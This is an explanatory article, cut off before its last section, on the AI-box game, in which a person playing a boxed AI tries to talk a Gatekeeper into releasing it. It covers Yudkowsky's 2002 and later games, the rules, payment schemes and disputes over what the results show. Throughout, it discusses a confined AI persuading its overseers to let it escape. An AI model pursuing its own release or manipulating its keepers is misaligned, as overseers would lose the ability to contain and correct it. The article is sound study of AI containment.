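# The AI-Box Games: Reported Results from 2002 and from Later Players

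## The AI-box game, its rules and what counts as a result

The AI-box game is a text conversation between two people. One, the AI party, plays an artificial intelligence shut inside a computer whose only link to the world is the chat window, and tries to talk its way out. The other, the Gatekeeper, plays the AI's keeper and alone decides whether to let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, reported two games in 2002, when he was a research fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He arranged them on SL4, a mailing list that discussed self-improving AI and how the public might react to it (Arctic Fox, 2001, *Making HAL Your Pal*). Several later players reported their games on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky co-founded. Players have published little besides who won, so the definition of winning matters a good deal.

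### The dispute

*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), the message that announced the game, presents the disagreement behind it as a dialogue. An advocate of the box suggests sealing an AI in hardware that can affect the world only through one channel to its original programmers, who would keep it there until they felt sure it was safe. A critic answers that this might hold an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, one well beyond human intelligence, would persuade its keepers to let it out. The advocate cannot see how, since a keeper can always say no, so the critic proposes an experiment in a private chat channel. The advocate may resolve beforehand to believe anything, as firmly as he likes, and will receive $10 if he has not let the AI out by the end.

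Yudkowsky had taken the critic's side for years. In December 1996, in *Re: Goal-based AI*, he wrote that such a machine would build an internal model of a human and work out a sequence of statements that led more or less inevitably to its release. In November 1999, in *Re: Asimov Laws*, he argued that a keeper's oath rests on reasoning and emotions, and that a superintelligence that could change those could change the oath, however much the keeper had invested in it. He added that he could not use such techniques himself. The following month, in *Re: purpose of AIs*, he came close to describing the later game, with an isolated computer, a text terminal, and a keeper who starts out absolutely determined not to let the machine go.

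None of this was evidence, and advocates of the box could fairly reply that nobody could name the words that would persuade someone to release the AI. The game was meant to move the argument forward by having a person play the AI. If a person can talk a confident Gatekeeper into a release, then the Gatekeeper's confidence was a poor guide to what he would do, and a cleverer speaker would presumably do at least as well. A failure by the AI party shows much less, because a superintelligence might still succeed where a person did not.

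Michael Wiik, a correspondent on the list where the announcement appeared, called the protocol ridiculous and asked what it could prove. Yudkowsky's reply of 7 July 2002 gave a narrow aim. He wanted to refute people who planned to keep an AI confined until it had convinced them that it was "Friendly" (his word for an AI that is safe by design), and who could not imagine anything it might say that would move them against their will. Another correspondent, Colin Hales, thought that an AI able to argue its way past a jailer would never have been confined in the first place. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but he expected people to keep proposing bigger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory, and considered all such proposals moot if the humans inside could not keep the AI in. The game therefore assumes that the locks and software work, and tests whether the AI can persuade its keeper to let it out.

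### The standard rules

Yudkowsky wrote his protocol in July 2002, after he had already played two games, and the standard rules are the ones he published then.

The players agree on a minimum length, usually two hours, and the Gatekeeper must talk to the AI party for at least that long. The AI party cannot lose before then unless it concedes. Once the minimum has passed, the Gatekeeper may leave, and if the AI is still in the box, the game ends as a hold, which is a win for the Gatekeeper. If the Gatekeeper chooses to stay, the game goes into overtime, where a release counts the same as it would earlier.

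Readers of the early results missed that two hours was only a minimum. Hal Finney, a programmer who followed the games, marvelled that two hours of conversation could undo a firm commitment. Yudkowsky replied that his second game had lasted about four hours, and that two hours was only what the Gatekeeper "*has to*" give. A later player's account, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, summarises the rule as an automatic win for any Gatekeeper who lasts two hours, which is true only if the Gatekeeper then stops talking. A Gatekeeper who continues risks a win already earned, whether out of curiosity, out of politeness or because the argument has begun to persuade them.

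The AI party (the person playing the AI) may not use inducements from outside the fiction, such as offering the other player a hundred dollars for a release or threatening to hurt him. Within the fiction, the AI may promise its keeper a cure for every disease or threaten him with ruin. A real bribe might well work, but it would not test the claim by advocates of the box that words alone could not persuade a keeper to release the AI.

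The same concern lies behind the strictest part of the protocol, the definition of a release. Yudkowsky counts a game as won by the AI party only when the Gatekeeper really and voluntarily lets the AI out. Suppose the AI party asks what a cricket umpire tells a batsman whose wicket has fallen, and the Gatekeeper types, "You are out." This doesn't count as a win, because the Gatekeeper was answering a question about cricket and made no decision about the AI. Suppose the AI party then asks for a connection that would let it read weather reports, and the Gatekeeper sees no harm in that and grants it. A real superintelligence might use such a connection to escape within the hour, but in the game the AI stays in its box until the Gatekeeper writes something like "All right, I'm letting you go" and means it.

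A result under these rules therefore doesn't cover unintended releases. A keeper may be more likely to grant partial access without understanding what it allows than to release the AI knowingly, but in the game a keeper who makes that mistake still wins. The restriction does make a reported release easier to interpret, because if the players followed the protocol, the keeper chose to release the AI.

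The Gatekeeper may refuse in almost any way he likes. He may answer an argument with a better one, with nonsense, or with a flat refusal, and he may even drop out of character to say that there is no AI and that he would like his $10. He must, however, keep talking until the minimum time is up. He need not act on an argument he finds sound, or do in the game what he would do in real life. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013), the player Tuxedage complained that the standard rules let a Gatekeeper type "k" after every statement without considering it, or look at Facebook during the game. His own version, the Tuxedage rules, forbids both. If he is right about the standard rules, a Gatekeeper who cares only about winning can win easily, which makes a release under them more surprising. It also makes a hold less significant, since the AI party may have spent two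 hours arguing with someone who was hardly reading.

In return, the AI party controls many of the facts inside the story. If the Gatekeeper says his engineers have tested the AI for honesty, the AI party decides how the test came out. It may also supply the backstory, such as who built the AI and why. Without some such rule, a Gatekeeper could end any argument by inventing a fact ("our scan shows that you are lying"), and the AI party could not contest it. The Gatekeeper can still accept that the AI has passed every test anyone could devise and refuse to let it out.

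Wiik had asked what would happen if the person playing the AI lied, perhaps starting with the promise to follow the protocol. Yudkowsky replied that the Gatekeeper has the final authority, "socially", over what violates the rules. The AI party wins only when the Gatekeeper sends a message stating "I let the AI out", and a Gatekeeper who thinks the other side cheated need not send it. Yudkowsky thought that if the AI party could get the Gatekeeper to consent even to a breach of the rules, that would show something in itself. The arrangement protects a Gatekeeper well against a dishonest opponent, but outsiders must rely on the good faith of the people involved, because two players could agree to report a release that never took place.

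The players also agree to secrecy. Neither may reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent, so outsiders have little else to rely on. When another correspondent asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky refused. He explained on 9 July 2002 that he did not want readers to go through a transcript and conclude that they would not have fallen for that. He thought that as long as advocates of the box did not know what had happened to the Gatekeeper, they would find it harder to convince themselves that it could not happen to them. He added, apparently as a joke, that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password".

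The reason for secrecy has some merit. An argument tailored to one Gatekeeper may look weak to everyone else, and a reader who dismisses it has not faced the argument that the same player would have tailored to him. But secrecy also prevents sceptics from checking whether the AI party kept its offers within the fiction, whether the Gatekeeper was trying to win, and whether he understood his last message as a release. A published transcript would have answered at least some of these questions, though with the drawback Yudkowsky named.

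### Handicap, stake and fee

Players have attached money to the game in different ways, and reports of "a game for $300" can mean quite different things. In Yudkowsky's protocol the money is a handicap: the AI party pays it to the Gatekeeper if the AI stays in the box. A Gatekeeper's stake runs the other way, and the Gatekeeper loses it only if he lets the AI out. A flat fee pays the AI party for its trouble and does not depend on the result. With a handicap of $10, a stake of $100 and a fee of $50, the payments would be these:

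| Kind of money | After a release | After a hold |
|---|---|---|
| Handicap of $10 | Nobody pays | The AI party pays the Gatekeeper $10 |
| Gatekeeper's stake of $100 | The Gatekeeper pays $100 | Nobody pays |
| Flat fee of $50 | The Gatekeeper pays $50 | The Gatekeeper pays $50 |

A handicap and a stake both give the Gatekeeper a reason to refuse and the AI party a reason to win. At equal sums, the Gatekeeper's reason is about equally strong in both cases, though people may well mind losing $100 of their own more than missing a $100 prize. A flat fee gives neither party such a reason, because the Gatekeeper pays it whatever he decides, though it may lead the AI party to prepare more.

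Some games combine these kinds of payment. In 2013 Tuxedage raised his price to $300 regardless of outcome, with a further $450 if he won as the AI party. A Gatekeeper on those terms would pay $300 if he kept the AI in and $750 if he released it, so only the $450 difference could give him a financial reason to keep it in. Yudkowsky mentions a variant in which the players make an even bet, which amounts to a handicap and a Gatekeeper's stake of the same size. Even a large stake is a weak substitute for what a real keeper would have to fear, but it means the Gatekeeper loses money by releasing the AI, which answers the suspicion that he did so because it was more amusing.

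### How a result becomes public

Because the conversation is secret, the players need to report the result in a way that strangers can believe. Yudkowsky suggests that they announce the game in advance and that the loser report the result afterward, which means the Gatekeeper if he let the AI out and the AI party if he did not.

A message from the loser is more credible than a boast from the winner because it is an admission against interest. Announcing the game in advance makes it harder for players to report their victories and leave out their losses, since someone on the list will ask if no result appears. Nobody can count the games that players arranged privately and never mentioned, and since a release makes a better story than a hold, any count of public reports probably contains too many releases.

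Finney (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, observed that the Gatekeepers had claimed to be firmly committed, but he could not tell how committed they really were, what harm they imagined would follow if they gave way, or even why they wanted to keep the AI in the box. He proposed a public conversation with the Gatekeeper before the game, in which third parties would question him and offer him reasons to refuse. Anyone could read the transcript afterwards. The game itself would stay secret, but outsiders could judge the resolve that the AI party had to overcome. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point and said he would suggest it the next time he set up a game.

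The proposal was good because it addressed the weakest step in drawing conclusions from a release. The game is supposed to refute people who are certain that nothing could persuade them to let the AI out. If a Gatekeeper was merely curious, or had never thought hard about why the AI should stay in the box, his change of mind shows little about people who have thought hard about it.

### A test, not a contest

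In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Anders Sandberg (2002), another correspondent on the list, suggested running the game as a role-playing scenario, with a setting that gave the players stronger motives to keep the AI in, and with an audience or a committee of Gatekeepers. He considered trying it on his own gaming group but feared they would be too easy to persuade, because they had accepted a gift from a disreputable posthuman at their last session.

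Yudkowsky was interested in the results but asked Sandberg to label them as role-playing. He wrote that both sides in a role-playing game should have a fair chance of winning, but if the AI's side had turned out to have no chance in his experiment, "that would have been a fair answer to the question". He also suspected that a role-playing version should let the AI escape by planting a Trojan Horse, a gift that hides a means of escape, which his own rules do not count as a release.

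The distinction explains why the standard rules seem so lopsided. The Gatekeeper can win by typing the same refusal for two hours, which would be a poor rule for an even match. Yudkowsky could allow it because advocates of the box had claimed that they could simply keep refusing, and rules that prevented this would have tested a different claim. For the same reason, the AI party's repeated losses alone don't justify changing the rules.

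Yudkowsky describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence", so calling the game an experiment can suggest more than he claimed for it. It had no control group and no representative sample of Gatekeepers. An anecdote can still count against the claim "nothing could make me let it out" if the person who made the claim sincerely believed it and then knowingly let the AI out, but it cannot show how likely the next Gatekeeper is to do the same.

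## The two games of 2002: Nathan Russell and David McFadzean

Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, and both Gatekeepers let it out. Nathan Russell was the Gatekeeper in March 2002, with a handicap of $10, and David McFadzean was the Gatekeeper in July, with a handicap of $20. Yudkowsky gives these details on the web page where he published the standard rules, and he links there to four SL4 messages about Russell's game and three about McFadzean's. He says almost nothing about who the two men were. In his announcement of 6 July, he lists each of them as "experimenter", which fits his view of the Gatekeeper as the person with a claim to test.

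### Russell's game, March 2002

Russell may have been more cautious than the confident advocate of the box in Yudkowsky's introductory dialogue, even though the $10 in the dialogue is the sum Yudkowsky had put up against him. Arepo (2011) wrote in the forum post *AI in a box* that Russell, the first Gatekeeper, had thought it unlikely he would let the AI out, and that the second had said he did not think it possible.

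Arepo was writing nine years after the games, so this is weak evidence of anyone's exact words. If it is right, though, the two releases don't count equally against the advocates of the box. Suppose Russell thought a release unlikely and would have put the chance at one in ten. Letting the AI out would then have surprised him, but it would not have shown his estimate to be wrong, since he would have expected one such Gatekeeper in ten to give way. A single release does refute a Gatekeeper who said it was "not possible" that he would let the AI out.

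In July, Finney recalled that both Gatekeepers had called themselves firmly committed. This is compatible with Arepo's summary, because a person can be determined to refuse and still accept that he may fail.

How long Russell held out is unclear. The agreed minimum was two hours, but a game ends early if the Gatekeeper lets the AI out, and when Yudkowsky discussed the length of the games in July he gave a figure only for McFadzean's. Some of the practical advice on his page probably comes from these games. He tells future players to compare clocks beforehand in case they live in different time zones, something he had "learned the hard way", and he recommends that the AI party ask for at least two hours because typing may be slower than expected. Two players taking turns at forty words a minute would produce 4,800 words between them in two hours, and fewer if either stopped to read or think.

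### McFadzean's game, July 2002

The second game was over by 6 July, when Yudkowsky announced his protocol, so it must have taken place in the first days of the month. The messages about Russell's game had been on the list since March. If McFadzean had followed them, he knew that another Gatekeeper had already let the same opponent out and could prepare for that, which makes his own decision to let the AI out harder to explain by surprise. Russell's decision may also have made McFadzean's easier, because a Gatekeeper who has heard that the AI gets out may half expect to let it out himself.

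McFadzean had promised to talk for two hours, after which he could have stopped and collected $20. He kept talking, then gave up the money by letting the AI out after what Yudkowsky remembered as "around four hours total".

Yudkowsky therefore had to persuade McFadzean twice, first to keep listening and then to release the AI. A keeper with a firm rule to leave after two hours would have beaten Yudkowsky in July. But the plan under dispute was to keep the AI confined until its programmers felt sure it was safe. They would have to keep talking to it, perhaps for months, with no set time at which they would win. Their position is closer to McFadzean's in his last two hours, when he was free to leave and chose to listen, than in his first two.

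The length also makes it less likely that a single sentence could persuade any keeper to release the AI, an idea that Yudkowsky's joke about a "root password" may have encouraged. If he had such a sentence, he either did not use it in the first two hours or used it and failed.

### What the players had agreed

According to Yudkowsky, the players agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. The standard rules did not exist yet, but he says that in both games he voluntarily followed what became the rules for the AI party, which would rule out bribes and verbal tricks.

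Outsiders depend on Yudkowsky's word here more than they would in a game under the published rules. If he had privately offered Russell $50, Russell could not have pointed to a rule against it, and the agreement on secrecy would have kept him from telling anyone. Yudkowsky had a motive to play fairly, since a bribe would have defeated his purpose. That is a reason to believe him, though a sceptic could answer that the audience would never have known about a bribe.

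Yudkowsky wishes he had thought to specify the Gatekeeper's share of the rules for the earlier games. Several of these rules stop the Gatekeeper from stalling. If he demands a cure for cancer as the price of release, the AI party can answer "here it is", and both players then treat the cure as real. If he asks for a week to think, the AI party can announce that the week has passed. Until the minimum time is up, he may not arrange for the AI's hardware to be destroyed as soon as it argues for its freedom. He also may not consult his friends or make the AI address an imaginary committee.

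Yudkowsky says he based the rules on his experience of the two games. Some may forbid moves that Russell or McFadzean tried, while others he could have foreseen without playing. No agreement barred the two Gatekeepers from using any of the moves these rules forbid, yet both let the AI out. In that respect, Yudkowsky's first two games were harder for the AI player to win than games under the standard rules.

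The missing rules make the releases harder to interpret. Under the standard rules, the Gatekeeper by default plays someone who knows the AI project intimately and understands at least as much as the player does about the Singularity, the expected arrival of machines that far surpass human intelligence. Neither Russell nor McFadzean had agreed on such a role. They may have imagined a dangerous machine or a fairly harmless one, and they may have answered as themselves or as a character.

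### Finney's objection

Finney noticed this gap two days after the announcement and asked about the Gatekeepers' "motivation, or simulated motivation". He didn't doubt the releases, and he agreed that a superintelligence should do far better than Yudkowsky.

A Gatekeeper has two kinds of reasons to keep the AI in the box. As a player, he wants his $10 or $20, and probably wants to be proved right in front of the list. As the keeper in the story, he is supposed to fear what a superintelligence might do to everyone alive once it is free. The second reason is far larger, but it affects him only if he takes the story seriously. If he doesn't, he has only a small prize and some pride at stake, and his letting the AI out would show little about what a keeper guarding a real one would do.

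One answer to Finney's doubt, which Yudkowsky did not give in his reply, is that a Gatekeeper who doesn't take the story seriously has less reason to give in as well as less reason to refuse. The AI's promises and threats are as fictional as the danger it poses, so someone unmoved by a fictional catastrophe shouldn't be moved much by the offer of a fictional cure. Finney's doubt is therefore most troubling if a Gatekeeper imagined the rewards of release much more vividly than the risks. Outsiders can't rule that out without knowing what Russell and McFadzean were thinking.

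Finney's remedy was to interview the Gatekeeper publicly before the game. Besides informing the spectators, the interview would have put some of the Gatekeeper's reputation behind refusing, since he would have told the whole list why the AI must stay in. He would have entered the game with other people's reasons as well as his own. The interview would also have had a drawback that Finney did not mention, because the AI party could have read it and learned the Gatekeeper's hopes and fears before the game began.

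Yudkowsky promised to suggest an interview next time, but Russell and McFadzean had already played by then. He added Finney's paragraph to his page under recommendations from readers, but the interview never became part of the protocol printed there. The protocol does suggest an advance announcement, but readers would not learn from it how firmly the Gatekeeper meant to refuse.

Yudkowsky had his own safeguard. The page states that he will accept as Gatekeepers only people who actually advocate a box as part of their strategy for the Singularity and who say they cannot imagine how even a transhuman AI would persuade them. He calls this his current policy, so he may have adopted it after one or both of the games. If Arepo's summary is right, McFadzean would probably have met the second condition and Russell might not have.

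Both games also tested a Gatekeeper who decided alone. Yudkowsky's list of variants for others to try includes one with several Gatekeepers, in which the AI party must convince all of them or a majority. He warned that it would take much more time than he had. If all the Gatekeepers must agree, a single stubborn one can keep the AI in the box, so a release by one person is little evidence of what such a committee would decide. Sandberg, who had raised the idea of a committee on the list, thought that a group meeting face to face would have faster and more complex exchanges than one meeting over the internet. He imagined the AI alone at the other end of a computer link.

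### Hales's objection

Colin Hales raised a doubt that no interview could settle, because it concerned the AI more than its keeper. He believed that a mind comes to understand the world only by being in it, and he compared a boxed AI to someone who learns the piano by correspondence, with no keyboard, fingers or ears. An AI that understood its keeper well enough to persuade him, he reasoned, must already have had contact with the outside, so it had never been in the box. An AI without that contact would not know what to say. If programmers instead copied a finished AI into the box, Hales regarded it as already free, since it came from outside.

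In his reply, Yudkowsky mentioned a case that Hales's argument does not rule out, in which people might train an AI with exposure to the outside and then put it in the box. The AI may learn a great deal about people while it is outside, and its makers may still box it before it can do much harm. It then keeps what it learned but can act on the world only through its keeper.

Hales was not satisfied, and in a second message that evening he called the scenario "nice as a game but flawed as a potential real situation" and added that confinement would make the AI worse. He argued that prisons surround offenders with more examples of bad behaviour. An AI that began life in isolation would learn from isolation and deprivation, which he thought was likely to produce an AI worth fearing. He preferred to keep it out of the box from the start so that it could learn niceness through contact with people,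 and he accepted that if this failed everyone might die.

If Hales was right that nobody would build the machine Yudkowsky was imitating, the two releases are evidence about people but tell us very little about how to confine an AI. His objection does not cast doubt on the releases themselves. Hales also had some fun with the game, ending his first message by asking for a good reason to take the $20 and his second with "No sale" and the sound of keys jangling. His refusal by e-mail is hardly comparable to holding out in a full game, since McFadzean talked for about four hours before he gave way.

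### Doubts about the releases themselves

Other readers doubted the results, and Yudkowsky collected some of their reactions in a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible*. One reader said he could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while he read other web pages. Another could not see why anyone would take the AI player seriously when $10 was at stake, and concluded that either the tests were fake or Yudkowsky was an evil genius with mind-control powers.

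The first of these readers was probably right about what the 2002 agreement allowed, but Russell and McFadzean evidently did not play that way, or it did not help them. The second reader makes too much of the $10. McFadzean's $20 came to about $5 an hour over four hours, and a person who agrees to such a game is more likely to be interested in the question than in the pay.

Faking the results would have required the help, or at least the silence, of two named people on the list where the messages about the games appeared. Members of that list accepted both releases as fact. Zero Powers, the correspondent who had asked to see the conversations, assumed that Yudkowsky had talked his way out both times. Finney and Hales argued about what the releases meant. None of them had seen the chat, so their acceptance does not rule out collusion between the players.

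Unreported games in which the AI stayed in the box are less of a concern at this date than later. In the announcement of 6 July, Yudkowsky wrote that there had been two such experiments "so far". If that was true, he had left out no failures and had been released in both of his games as the AI party.

Russell and McFadzean are both on record as having let out a man playing an AI. The decision cost Russell a $10 prize and McFadzean a $20 one, but neither had staked any of his own money. Their games are enough to trouble anyone who is certain that he could never be talked into a release, particularly if McFadzean really had said that a release was impossible. A Gatekeeper who stood to lose his own money might have been much harder to persuade.

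## Yudkowsky's three later games for large stakes

Yudkowsky later played three Gatekeepers who had a good deal of their own money at risk. One let him out and two kept him in. He reported these games near the end of *Shut up and do the impossible*, an essay published by October 2008. He did not name the players or give a date or an amount for any single game. The names come from LessWrong, where two of the Gatekeepers have also described how they approached the game.

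### The offers

Yudkowsky says that people began offering him thousands of dollars after the first two games. He gives the example of a challenger who promises to pay $5,000 if Yudkowsky can persuade him to let the AI out. In this arrangement the Gatekeeper risks money, whereas in 2002 only Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky checked that the challengers could afford to lose, and then played three of them.

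Yudkowsky does not say that anyone actually played for $5,000. The best clue to the real sums is a later comment by Carl Shulman, the Gatekeeper who let him out. Shulman thought the outside money in these three games was more than 100 times what it had been before. The 2002 stakes were $10 and $20, and 100 times that is $1,000 or $2,000, so his recollection fits stakes in the thousands but doesn't establish the stake of any one game.

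The challengers also differed from the people Yudkowsky had set out to refute. In the essay he writes that they did not seem sincerely convinced that they could resist even a transhuman AI. They were curious, and the money tempted him. If he judged them correctly, his stated policy of playing only convinced advocates of the box would have ruled them out.

This limits what Yudkowsky could gain from the games besides money. A release would not refute anyone, but a refusal would still show that he could not persuade everyone who agreed to play.

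The larger stakes also gave Yudkowsky more reason to win. In 2002 a win only saved him a small payment, but in these games it could earn him thousands. He describes his play in defeat as "a desperate effort", so lack of trying is unlikely to explain his two losses.

### Shulman, Wallace and D. Alex

A comment on LessWrong lists all five of Yudkowsky's games in order, starting with the two releases of 2002. According to the list, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, let the AI out in the third game, and Russell Wallace and someone called D. Alex kept it in the box in the fourth and fifth. This order matches the essay, in which Yudkowsky wins the first of the three later games and loses the next two.

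In a LessWrong discussion in 2013, Shulman confirmed to Yudkowsky that he had been "the 1 success out of 3, preceding the two losses", meaning that he was a Gatekeeper who let the AI out. The standard rules recommend that Gatekeepers report such a result, though Shulman did so years after the game.

Wallace answered questions in the comments under *Shut up and do the impossible*. He would not discuss specifics, but he said that Yudkowsky had used no cheap tricks and that both of them had followed the spirit of the protocol as well as its letter. He wrote that he had treated whether to let the AI out as a serious question throughout the game, but had never been "on the verge of doing it".

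Wallace was also more confident than Yudkowsky's description of the challengers suggests. He wrote that he believed no possible entity could persuade him to do arbitrary things over IRC, the chat system used for such games, if it knew only what it could learn about him by ordinary means. He did not know what would happen if an AI had a copy of his mind and enough computing power to run endless experiments on it.

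That is close to the claim Yudkowsky had originally wanted to test, but not the same. Someone may be sure that nobody could make him do whatever they wanted and still allow that there might be a good argument for letting an AI out. Wallace also wrote this after he won, which may have made him more confident than he had been before the game.

One commenter, Ron Garret, asked how anyone could know that Yudkowsky hadn't invented Wallace. Wallace jokingly replied that he hadn't let the AI out. This is a fair argument that he was real, because someone inventing witnesses to his own persuasiveness would more naturally invent one who had given in. A careful fraud might add a few losses to make the wins believable, but he would presumably have publicized them. Yudkowsky left his losses off his web page and mentioned them years later, at the end of a long essay about something else.

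Another reader of the essay observed that the losses count against the theory that Yudkowsky had a reliable trick for winning. They also don't fit well with the idea that he paid Gatekeepers to report a release, since he could have paid for two more such reports.

There is much less information about D. Alex, only a name, a result and Shulman's guess about how D. Alex felt about the money. The result looks fairly secure, because Yudkowsky admits to two losses and Wallace accounts for only one of them.

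The dates and lengths of the three games are uncertain, but they must have taken place between July 2002, when Yudkowsky had played only twice, and October 2008. In the essay, Yudkowsky mentions neither an advance announcement nor a message from a loser. One reader, intrigued by the losses, commented under the essay to ask for details of the participants and stakes, and for the statements of defeat.

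### Did the money keep the AI in?

A reader, David, suggested in the same comments that Yudkowsky would lose more often if a Gatekeeper had to pay thousands of dollars for letting him out. Somebody pointed out that the end of the essay already reported such a test. Yudkowsky had won both of his games for small prizes but then lost two of the three for large stakes, which seems to support David's idea.

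Wallace rejected it in his own case. He wrote under the essay that he would not have signed up if the money had mattered more to him than playing properly and finding out what would happen. He said he had no attention to spare for the money during the game, and was so absorbed in the scene that in an earthquake he would probably have worked the tremor into the story before leaving his keyboard.

Shulman, who had let the AI out, explained in 2013 that he had gone into his game intending to be indifferent to the stakes because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thought Yudkowsky could not beat anyone who had a meaningful reason outside the game to win, whether money or status. Beating Shulman had made Yudkowsky overconfident, so he accepted two more challenges and lost both. Shulman suspected that Wallace and D. Alex had been less indifferent to the money than he was.

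He was prepared to bet that Yudkowsky would lose to a random Gatekeeper playing for high stakes, or to one who was merely eager to tell the internet that he had won. He made an exception for people who had put the money in escrow, with a third party, before the game. Presumably someone who has already handed over the money has half accepted losing it, and so feels less pressure to win it back by refusing to let the AI out.

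Shulman's theory therefore concerns how much the Gatekeeper cares about winning, and the size of the stake matters only if it affects that. His own game illustrates the difference, since the sum was apparently large but he still let the AI out. The theory is hard to test because outsiders can sometimes learn what a Gatekeeper stood to lose, but have only his word for how much he minded losing it. After any release, a defender of the theory can say that the Gatekeeper must have been indifferent.

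Wallace's testimony fits poorly with Shulman's theory, though it doesn't contradict it. The two men describe rather similar motives, but Shulman, who wanted to see the methods, opened the box, while Wallace, who wanted to find out what would happen, was never tempted to. Shulman claimed that a real outside motive is enough to make a Gatekeeper keep the box closed, which allows that some people will keep it closed without one. If Wallace was such a person, his game is no evidence for the theory. That leaves only D. Alex's refusal to support it, and Shulman was guessing at how D. Alex felt about the money.

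Wallace may also have been wrong about what motivated him. The money could have made him more determined beforehand, even if he forgot about it during the conversation. The chance to gain status as the first Gatekeeper to beat Yudkowsky could have had the same effect, assuming the list has the order right.

Yudkowsky seems to have accepted part of this point, that a Gatekeeper's willingness to lose makes a difference. In the 2013 discussion, when the subject turned to offering a bet to people who had not proposed it themselves, he wrote that games for higher stakes were "hard enough already", since he had been "1 for 3 on those when I called a halt". He expected such people to lack the background to play the keeper's role, and to be much less willing to lose the money than someone who had offered to bet it. The challengers he did play had at least proposed a large stake, which suggests that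 they were more relaxed about losing than most people would be, but two of the three still refused to let him out.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky described a harder version of the game in which the Gatekeeper can destroy the AI at any moment by typing two words, and has told his friends that he will do so as soon as the game starts. The AI party can get one sentence onto the screen first. Yudkowsky thought he had a decent chance of winning even this version if the Gatekeeper believed he could keep a superhuman AI in a box and if someone offered stakes huge enough to make Yudkowsky play again. Shulman expected Yudkowsky's success rate to be poor.

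### Which motives a real keeper would have

One commenter complained that Shulman had not taken the game seriously. The commenter argued that, however Shulman felt about his own money, his character was guarding a possibly dangerous machine and should have had everything to lose.

Another defended him by separating the stakes in the story from the stakes outside it. If the AI persuades the Gatekeeper, within the story, that the world would be better off with it free, the Gatekeeper has no reason left to refuse. But a player who stands to lose $5,000 still has a reason, even if release would be best for the imaginary world. On this view, the most realistic game has no outside stakes, provided the Gatekeeper can really pretend to be in the situation.

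The argument is good as far as it goes. An outside stake gives the Gatekeeper a reason to refuse that no argument inside the story can answer, and a real keeper might have no equivalent. But the argument depends heavily on its proviso, which again raises Finney's doubt about whether Gatekeepers take the imaginary danger seriously. Another commenter remarked that the Gatekeeper inside the game has no grounds to believe anything the AI promises or threatens.

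Someone else asked whether Shulman's theory implied a serious difference between the game and reality, where the stakes would be enormous. It appears to have been Shulman who replied that it did, but that the difference could affect a keeper's decision in either direction. A real keeper would face penalties for releasing an AI against orders, but could also hope to benefit from letting it out. In the game both are imaginary, and a cash stake restores only the reason to refuse. The two games in which the keeper refused may therefore overstate how firmly people would resist an AI that could actually cure their illnesses or make them rich, while a release by an indifferent player may understate how cautious someone would be with a real machine.

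The writer of that reply went on to support confinement, along with other limits on what an AI can do. He thought such measures would work better on AIs only modestly more intelligent than humans, but that they needed few resources and might help with a wider range of AIs. Most people he had talked to at the Singularity Institute (the former name of Yudkowsky's organisation) and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute felt the same. He wrote that the game was fun and provided "a bit of evidence", but did not show that boxing was useless. If the writer was Shulman, he held this view despite having let the AI out himself.

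### Why Yudkowsky stopped

Yudkowsky explains in the essay that he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose. He calls himself a sore loser and says that both the losing and the desperation hurt, and that the experience wrecked him for that day and the next.

In the comments he added two reasons that have more to do with the other player. Going all out against someone meant practising abilities that he did not think he ought to practise. He had also come to doubt that his opponents had really consented. The protocol on his web page frees the AI party from "all ethical constraints that usually govern persuasive argument", and a Gatekeeper who agrees to play accepts that. Yudkowsky thought he had found a clever way to use everything he had and still behave ethically, but then it occurred to him that his opponents probably did not understand what they were agreeing to.

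Yudkowsky's doubt about consent applies to every game he had played, so he could have raised it after a win. He stopped only after two losses, which suggests that losing had a lot to do with his decision, and he more or less admits this. The two reasons are compatible. Someone who plays harder as he falls behind may well learn only by losing what he is willing to do to another person, and only then ask whether that person had agreed to it.

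In the same comment, Yudkowsky gives a motive for the original games besides refuting advocates of the box. He believed he had an ability that his ethics forbade him to use in ordinary life, and the game let him test whether he was really giving something up or overestimating himself. The later results were informative for that purpose whatever the challengers believed about AI, because they showed him that the ability had limits.

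### The incomplete page and its consequences

The web page where Yudkowsky published the standard rules lists only two games, those with Russell and McFadzean, as of a July 2026 copy. In the essay he explains that he never got around to adding the later three, which is believable because the omission hides a win as well as two losses. The omission still makes his record look better than it is, since anyone who relies on the page will think the AI party won every time. Yudkowsky's full record is three releases in five games.

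The omission has misled people. One reader of *Shut up and do the impossible* knew only about the successes when he decided, halfway through, to offer Yudkowsky a game, staking $2,000 against $100. He then learned of the losses in the final paragraphs, and they made him more sceptical that Yudkowsky could persuade him. Nearly three years after the essay appeared, Arepo was still discussing the game on another forum as if there had been only two experiments, both ending in release.

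Writers who know about the later games sometimes get them wrong. *AI in a Box Experiment*, a blog post for general readers, reports that Gatekeepers kept the box locked in about 60% of games. The only AI party it names is Yudkowsky, and Gatekeepers let him out in three of his five games. The post therefore seems to have reported his 60% release rate as the hold rate, which was 40%.

It also describes a single Gatekeeper who offered $5,000, and says Yudkowsky won "one out of the three times they attempted the experiment". Yudkowsky played three different opponents, Shulman, Wallace and D. Alex, and gave the $5,000 figure to illustrate the offers he was getting. The paper's wording suggests that the same two people played three times for $5,000. Another retelling, *AI-Box Experiment*, presents the two-hour minimum of the first games as a time limit.

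*AI-box experiment*, an article on RationalWiki, a website devoted to debunking pseudoscience, interprets the wins as victories over Yudkowsky's "own acolytes" and the losses as defeats by outsiders. If this were accurate, it would offer an alternative to Shulman's theory, because people who already admired Yudkowsky might have given way to him at any stake.

The division between insiders and outsiders is less clear than the article suggests. Yudkowsky also recalls that McFadzean had ruled out a release beforehand, which made McFadzean an opponent on the question in dispute. Wallace, supposedly an outsider, vouched for Yudkowsky's honesty in a comment under his essay. Shulman is the easiest person on the winners' list to call an insider, but he said he let the AI out so easily because he did not mind losing the money.

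## Tuxedage in 2013: a loss to MixedNuts and a win over SoundLogic

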